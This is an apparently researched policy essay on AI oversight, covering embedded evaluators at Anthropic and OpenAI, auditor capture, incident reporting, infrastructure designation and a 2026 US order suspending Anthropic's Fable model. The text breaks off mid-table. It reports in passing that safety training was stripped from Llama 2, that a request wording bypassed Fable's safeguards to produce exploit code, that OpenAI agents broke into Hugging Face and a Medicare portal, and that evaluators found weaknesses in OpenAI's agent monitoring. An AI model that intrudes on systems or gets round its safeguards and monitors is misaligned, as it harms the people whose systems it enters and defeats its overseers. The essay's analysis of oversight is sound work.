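The strongest objection to open-weight models is that criminals can use them too. Once a developer has published a model, it can't withdraw it from a hospital or from a criminal. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The risk of misuse is a good reason not to publish a frontier model that can break into computer systems, but a weak reason to withhold a small model that only ranks emergency patients.

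A developer can also install a model on a customer's machines without publishing its weights. Anthropic did this for the Pentagon, and afterwards it could not alter or shut down the installed copies. The customer has to guard the weights against theft, which an army can do more easily than a hospital. An installed copy frees the customer from the developer's later decisions, but not from those it made in training.

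### Public computing capacity

Governments can support alternatives by buying computers that private operators don't control. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model they trained on the public Alps supercomputer. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial models, but Apertus showed that public institutions can train a general-purpose model and let anyone run it.

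A research computer would make a poor emergency service for hospitals. Researchers usually apply for time on it and wait in a queue, whereas a triage model has to respond within seconds at any hour. A government that wanted to provide a fallback would have to reserve machines, staff them at night and rehearse with the hospitals. Most of those machines would be idle in ordinary weeks, unless researchers used them and agreed to stop in an emergency.

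Public capacity also makes the government an operator. The government could favour some hospitals, monitor how they use the service or cut off a public body that had criticised it. Hospitals would be safer if they could use public machines without giving up their commercial suppliers, because they could then leave either the government or a supplier.

The more immediate benefit may be independent research. Marciniak argues that universities need enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. With public machines, researchers could run an open-weight triage model on thousands of cases and publish its faults. They would still need access from the operator to test a closed model this way.

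## Independent inspection, disclosure and whistleblowing

A supplier that gives researchers access to a closed triage model can attach conditions. Besides access, inspectors acting for patients need the skill to interpret what they find, independence from the supplier, freedom to publish, and someone with the power to act on their findings. A skilled team that isn't allowed to publish can warn only the supplier, and a published report could wrongly reassure every hospital that reads it if the team saw only documents the supplier picked.

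### Who controls the test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes design authority, which means deciding what an evaluation tests and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access it needs. Of the twelve African evaluation projects the paper examined, only the two whose African teams held both kinds of authority reached a high degree of independence. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the result is partly built into the definitions, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

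Government institutes that test AI together divide the work in a similar way. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them, and the scoring used its tools. Lack of money can't fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model in any of the three joint exercises either.

If the triage supplier invites outside doctors to write 500 test cases and then runs the cases itself, the doctors can't follow up a strange result or repeat the test after the next update. They would be much more independent if they could do both, and publish the results, without the supplier's permission.

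### How much each kind of access reveals

| Access | What inspectors could learn about the triage model | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | It ranks a 75-year-old below a 45-year-old with the same symptoms | Whether the supplier knew; any model it uses only internally |
| Internal systems and records | Test results by age, complaints, training data, the date of each update | Files nobody mentioned and warnings nobody wrote down |
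| Continuing presence | Staff concerns, and decisions while the supplier can still change them | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Many people can cheaply test a system through its interface, but the operator may recognise the tester. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. University researchers had found higher emissions by measuring cars on the road. Inspectors could likewise check a triage model in ordinary use by sending some of their test cases through an ordinary hospital's account.

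METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface with more access than customers get (METR 2026). OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

Access to records lets evaluators check a company's claims about itself. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, received written answers and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction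 hides a password or a dangerous fault.

An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison also suggests a danger, because inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect may adopt their assumptions. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks they worked in.

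### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest inspection powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the source code as well as the interface. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

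The American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shares the main duties of California's SB 53. Both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

| Law | Who chooses and pays the inspector | Internal deployment | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Largely outside if the developer never puts the model on the market | Orders up to recall; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
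| California's SB 53 | No compulsory audit | The developer assesses the risk and sends the state summaries | Up to $1 million per violation of the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | The developer assesses the risk, much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million penalty would be 0.002% of revenue. The California penalty applies to breaches of duty, such as making a false statement or failing to follow the company's own framework. So a developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it may owe nothing, even if outsiders consider its model unsafe.

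The newer state laws add outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, with annual audits from 2028. California will designate and oversee the organisations that verify AI risks. A state can use this power to exclude auditors who are incompetent or have a conflict of interest, but if developers can choose freely among approved auditors, they can still look for a lenient one. It is too early to know whether developers will fix the problems that auditors find in either state. Audits limited to released models would miss the internal agents that have caused some of the worst incidents so far.

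Congress has considered a stricter draft, published in June by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would have required outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A year of violations could cost up to $365 million, enough to matter even to a very large developer.

The European powers are also only a few months old, so there is little record of their use to judge them by. The Commission has to find people who can understand a frontier training run, and AI companies can usually pay those people more.

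### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Voluntary inspection has advanced faster than legal requirements for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators embed in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, giving them "employee-like access".

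The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. They and the evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, which might protect secrets but would discourage staff from speaking openly.

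On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

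| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | A narrower topic for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Limited; for Apollo, OpenAI has to approve employees or join the process |
| Internal messages | Access to internal systems, with exceptions | No access to Slack, the staff messaging service |
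| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information; other limits vary |

OpenAI's arrangements are short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system often misses dangerous actions. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

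Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The access still falls well short of what Altman promised. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which would be an inspector's most basic task.

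The assessments may still be useful. An earlier pilot helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, though it did less to help outsiders judge them. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several weaknesses. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

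Anthropic's terms for METR are much closer to independent inspection, but no other evaluator has them. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without a permanent team inside the company, so the new reviews don't yet show how much the closer access adds. No law requires Anthropic to keep admitting METR after an embarrassing finding.

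### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee the results.

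The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it states that laws might eventually follow (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

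The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether a company has done what it promised, but the Accord provides no penalty if it hasn't. The administration does have other ways to put pressure on a company it dislikes.

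### Incident reports

An annual audit can come months after a failure, so regulators also need prompt reports. California requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. Europe's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

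OpenAI reported its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal at least 29 days after recording it. A five-day reporting deadline would have cut that delay by more than three weeks, but a deadline can't help until the developer has noticed the breach.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. California's definition would probably exclude the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody. A law could require short reports of such near misses and fuller reports of serious harm. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would instead create a voluntary reporting system.

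Voluntary reporting can work if people have a reason to use it. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. Most of these reports come from individuals such as pilots and air traffic controllers, not from airlines, which have share prices to protect. An AI company that expects bad publicity and no benefit from reporting has much less reason to report voluntarily.

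### Why staff reports matter

Employees may be the only people who can contradict an operator's account of its internal systems, as the former Fujitsu engineer did with the Horizon system. An employee of an AI company can also tell an inspector which test results to ask for, even without handing over any documents.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary protections didn't help the signatories because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

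SB 53 covers some of these dangers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, but an engineer in another department who reports the same danger may not be protected. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, though it too is mostly about breaches of law.

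The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

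A dispute at OpenAI shows where these protections could fall short. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing its intellectual property (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns (thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

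The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But whistleblower laws are mainly written for reports to managers, regulators and legislators, and METR is none of these. If embedded evaluators are to do some of a regulator's work, employees need the same protection when they speak to an evaluator as when they speak to the government. The protection should cover honest reports that turn out to be wrong, since one employee rarely has all the facts and the evaluator can check the claim before publishing it.

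### Auditor capture

An auditor that depends on a company for income or access has reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor expects to earn a profit of $2 million a year from the triage supplier for five years, and an honest, critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. That report has an expected cost of $3 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of leading to a scandal that costs the auditor $20 million, its expected cost is only $1 million.

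There are several ways to change this:

- **Liability.** If a court could make the auditor pay $100 million for hiding a fault, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $5 million, more than the cost of honesty.
- **Rotation.** If the auditor had to leave after one more year, it would have only $2 million of future profit at stake, and honesty would cost $600,000.
- **Random assignment and public funding.** If a public body picked the auditor by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a pool, the supplier couldn't punish honesty by hiring someone else.

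Non-profits have a weaker version of the same problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has less need for fees from developers, but it still needs their permission to enter.

Some early arrangements at AI companies have plainer conflicts of interest. Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work itself. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's work for OpenAI will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Neither relationship proves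 that an evaluator has hidden anything.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce auditor capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

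For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. The regulator could impose costly penalties on those plants, including closure, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

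The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve on its own. Smoke is also easier to audit than AI. A technician can repeat a reading and compare it with a legal limit, but experts disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. For a triage model, though, a second team could rerun a random tenth of the test cases, and both teams could compare the rankings with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

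Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from, and few organisations can assess a frontier model. Auditors spend months learning a company's systems, and frequent rotation would waste that time, so the lead examiner might change every few years while some of the team stays. Random assignment limits the government as well as the company. It makes it harder for a ministry that buys AI from a supplier to pick a lenient auditor to protect its purchase, or a hostile one to punish a critic.

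Even honest inspectors achieve little if nobody acts on their reports. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists tested the effect of Gujarat's regulator doubling inspections at randomly chosen plants. The plants complied only slightly more. The extra inspections found many violations, but the regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, so ordinary violators had little to fear from another visit.

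## Service duties, emergency orders and public ownership

If the hospital network's supplier fails or refuses to serve it, inspectors and fines cannot keep triage running. Governments have long had tools to control the service itself in electricity, railways and banking. The table lists these tools roughly from weakest to strongest. Each stronger tool moves more decisions from the operator to the state, which may misuse that power.

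| Tool | What the state can do | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Designation as essential | Name the service and watch it more closely | Whom to serve, and on what terms |
| Duty to serve | Forbid unfair refusals and unequal terms | How to run the service |
| Separation | Bar the operator from competing with its own customers | Everything within its remaining business |
| Failure plan | Make the operator prepare for its own collapse | Everything until it fails |
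| Step-in right | Run the service for a time | Little until the state leaves |
| Emergency order | Stop a service, or compel it, at once | Whatever the order leaves alone |
| Ownership | Appoint the managers | Nothing |

### Naming a supplier as critical

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to test their exit plans, also lets three European financial regulators supervise technology suppliers directly. To choose the suppliers, the regulators began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PwC Legal lists the criteria, including how heavily the financial system relies on a supplier, how easily customers could replace it and how much harm a disruption would do. The regulators published the first list on 18 November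 2025. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that it has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so the regulators can oversee their models mostly through the cloud companies that resell them.

According to FStech's *EU names 19 'critical' tech providers under DORA*, the regulators can examine a designated provider's governance, risk management and resilience, and recommend changes. A provider that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about $1.4 million a day, or $250 million in total. A provider that cooperates with the inspection but ignores the recommendations pays no penalty. As a last resort, national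 regulators can order banks to stop using its service, but this threat is less believable the more banks need the provider.

Britain has a similar regime. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to finance, and the financial regulators then set rules for them and can restrict their services if they break the rules. The regime took effect in January 2025, but a year later a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet named any suppliers.

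### Proposals to designate AI in the United States

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, but AI isn't one of them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) asked the president to designate AI as a sector covering model developers, data centres, chip makers and the services that deliver models to customers.

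A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a new sector: its members provide common functions, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules fail to manage its risks, and government coordination would help. The second test resembles part of the earlier test for indispensability. But all four apply to a whole sector, and none covers one company's ability to withdraw a service on purpose.

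CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists the benefits of designation, including threat intelligence, cybersecurity software and help after an attack, often free of charge. These would help protect operators from attackers but do little to protect customers from the operators themselves, since none of them would oblige the triage supplier to accept an audit or keep serving the hospitals. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to authorise minimum security standards, which would impose stricter obligations on the companies, but only on security.

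Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that agencies would fight over which of them would lead the sector. A full designation may not be necessary, because a programme launched in July lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues against classifying AI as infrastructure, saying that lawmakers produce contradictory rules by treating it variously as infrastructure, a product and a platform. The paper proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. The contradictions are a real problem, but this remedy could draw attention away from the company that decides whether the system runs. Lawmakers could avoid much of the contradiction by attaching duties to a use, such as emergency triage, however the software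 is classified.

### Whether designation entrenches the company it names

Designation could strengthen an operator by adding compliance costs that smaller rivals can't afford, or by persuading lenders that the government would never let it fail. If that belief let the operator borrow $100 billion at 5% while its rivals paid 6%, it would save $1 billion a year, which it could use to undercut them.

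This happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies that Congress had created. The government did not officially guarantee their debts, but investors lent to them at low interest rates because they assumed it would cover those debts if the companies could not. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies and kept them solvent.

Other companies have fought to avoid designation. After the 2008 crisis, American regulators designated four large insurers and finance companies as important to the whole financial system, which subjected them to stricter supervision. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and General Electric sold most of its finance business to shed the designation. The two companies probably wouldn't have done this if the implied promise of a rescue had been worth more to them than the burden of supervision.

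Designation therefore seems most likely to entrench a company when it brings help without duties. By that standard, the American proposals for AI, which consist largely of help, are riskier than the European regime. Designation can also be good advertising. European law lets a supplier ask to be designated, while Britain's rules forbid a designated supplier to suggest that regulators endorse it. In SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik supports designation but warns against a "compliance ceiling", where companies do no more than meet the official standard.

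### Duties to serve on equal terms

In the 1870s, nine firms controlled the fourteen warehouses that handled Chicago's grain on its way east. Illinois capped their charges, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the cap because the public depended on the warehouses. Electricity and telephone companies later had a broader duty to serve everyone in their area on reasonable and equal terms.

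In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying this tradition to AI. They argue that parts of the industry resemble railways and power grids, because building them costs so much that few companies can compete. A company that owns several layers of the industry can also favour its own products over those of customers who depend on it. Competition lawsuits usually come after the damage, so Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that apply in advance, such as equal access and limits on owning several layers. They also support a public alternative to commercial computing.

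Their argument is stronger for chips and clouds than for models, where open-weight developers are only about four months behind and the leading supplier has recently changed. Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. The board that controlled American air routes and fares from 1938 to 1978 admitted no new major airline in that time.

A duty to serve would stop a model developer from cutting off a triage company that hospitals rely on just because one of the developer's rivals had bought it. But the same duty could have forced Anthropic to supply the Pentagon for uses it had refused. Utility law offers little basis for an exception, since American railways have to carry chlorine even though they would rather not. A legislature would have to write one, for instance by letting an operator forbid a use if it publishes the limit and applies it to every customer.

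### Separating lines of business

A duty of equal treatment is hard to enforce when the operator competes with its customers. If the model's developer started selling its own triage product, it could give the hospitals' supplier slower service and blame technical trouble. Barring the operator from competing with its customers removes the motive. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could favour its own coal. The Supreme Court soon weakened the rule by letting railways keep shares in mining companies.

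An AI version might bar cloud companies from owning model developers, or model developers from selling medical applications. Shareholdings would matter here too, because Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A strict rule would cut developers off from some of their richest backers, which could leave hospitals with fewer frontier models to choose from. A narrower rule that covered only applications in which a refusal endangers life would do less harm.

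### Plans for orderly failure

Large banks must write plans, often called living wills, for closing down without a public rescue. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Governments may also set aside an existing plan. Swiss authorities had spent years preparing for a failure of Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they used emergency powers to arrange its sale to UBS.

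The triage supplier would have to state in its plan who can run the model, who receives its parameters and how the cloud company gets paid. If staff and computing cost $1 million a month, the supplier would need to set aside $9 million to keep the service going for the nine months the hospitals need to replace it.

Under British energy law, the government can ask a court to appoint a special administrator when a large supplier fails. The special administrator's first duty is to keep customers supplied at the lowest reasonable cost until somebody rescues or buys the business, whereas an ordinary administrator works mainly for the company's creditors. Courts first used this regime for a supplier in November 2021, when Bulb collapsed with more than 1.5 million customers. Those customers kept their gas and electricity, and Octopus Energy bought the business a year later. The state lent billions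 of pounds in the meantime, and Octopus repaid about £3 billion of that in 2024.

When a small electricity supplier fails, the regulator moves its customers to another company within days, because one company's electricity is the same as another's. Triage models aren't interchangeable, so an AI supplier would need a special administrator even if it were small.

### Stepping in when an operator refuses

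An operator may also refuse to provide a service it could afford to run. A step-in right lets a public body or a customer temporarily take over the service, under a contract or a law. In April 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are extremely hard to restart once they cool. Parliament met on a Saturday and within a day passed a law letting ministers direct the company and enter its site by force. Officials bought raw materials and the furnaces kept running, although Jingye still owned them.

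Stepping into an AI company would be harder. Officials would need its passwords, cloud accounts and model parameters, and engineers who know the system. Those engineers might resign, whereas the steelworkers wanted the furnaces to stay open. A British minister can't take over a data centre in Virginia. The hospital network could prepare by negotiating a contract that gives it the right to step in and requires a deposited copy of the model and a yearly rehearsal of the takeover.

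Another government may also retaliate. In September 2025 the Netherlands issued an order giving itself powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, which threatened car production in Europe, and the Dutch government suspended the order after about seven weeks.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to word requests that got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

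The administration and Anthropic disagree about what followed. David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

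At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. By 10:29 that evening, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was reporting that they were offline.

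### The stated grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's two legal grounds: a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. The order also applied to foreigners from every country, although the regulation concerns particular countries.

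The department uses this kind of letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs an export licence. This one became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covered the case. A Fable user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on American servers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

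Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal theory was at least plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers could include instructions for a cyberattack. That argument is a stronger justification for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking every foreign user.

Legion, a legal technology startup, sued the US government on 23 June. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion's lawyer said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once the government lifted the order, and no court decided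 the question.

### How the order ended

Congress learned little while the order was in force. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (Members of Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff to work beside official testers and computing power for research. Fortune (2026)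 reports that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean either fixing a security problem or political obedience.

The order may have reduced the danger very little. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government published no evidence against it. The pressure led to a repair, though it's unclear whether a shutdown was necessary.

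The episode shows that the American government can stop an AI service worldwide within hours, without publishing its reasons. It doesn't show how much harm such an order would do to an established service, because Fable had been on sale for three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. National Law Review warned that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model could lose service even if all their users were American. If the triage supplier had let its product switch to Fable on 10 June, the hospitals could have lost the product on a Friday evening.

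The government has since used the order as a warning. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place or was required. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with its voluntary testing scheme, he said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few vetted partners at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

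The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States also lacks proportionate remedies. With Fable, officials might have ordered Anthropic to block the one technique within 48 hours.

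### A statute for emergencies

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute to set a fair and transparent process. One attempt at such a statute is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The table compares the June order with the text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

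| | Order of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
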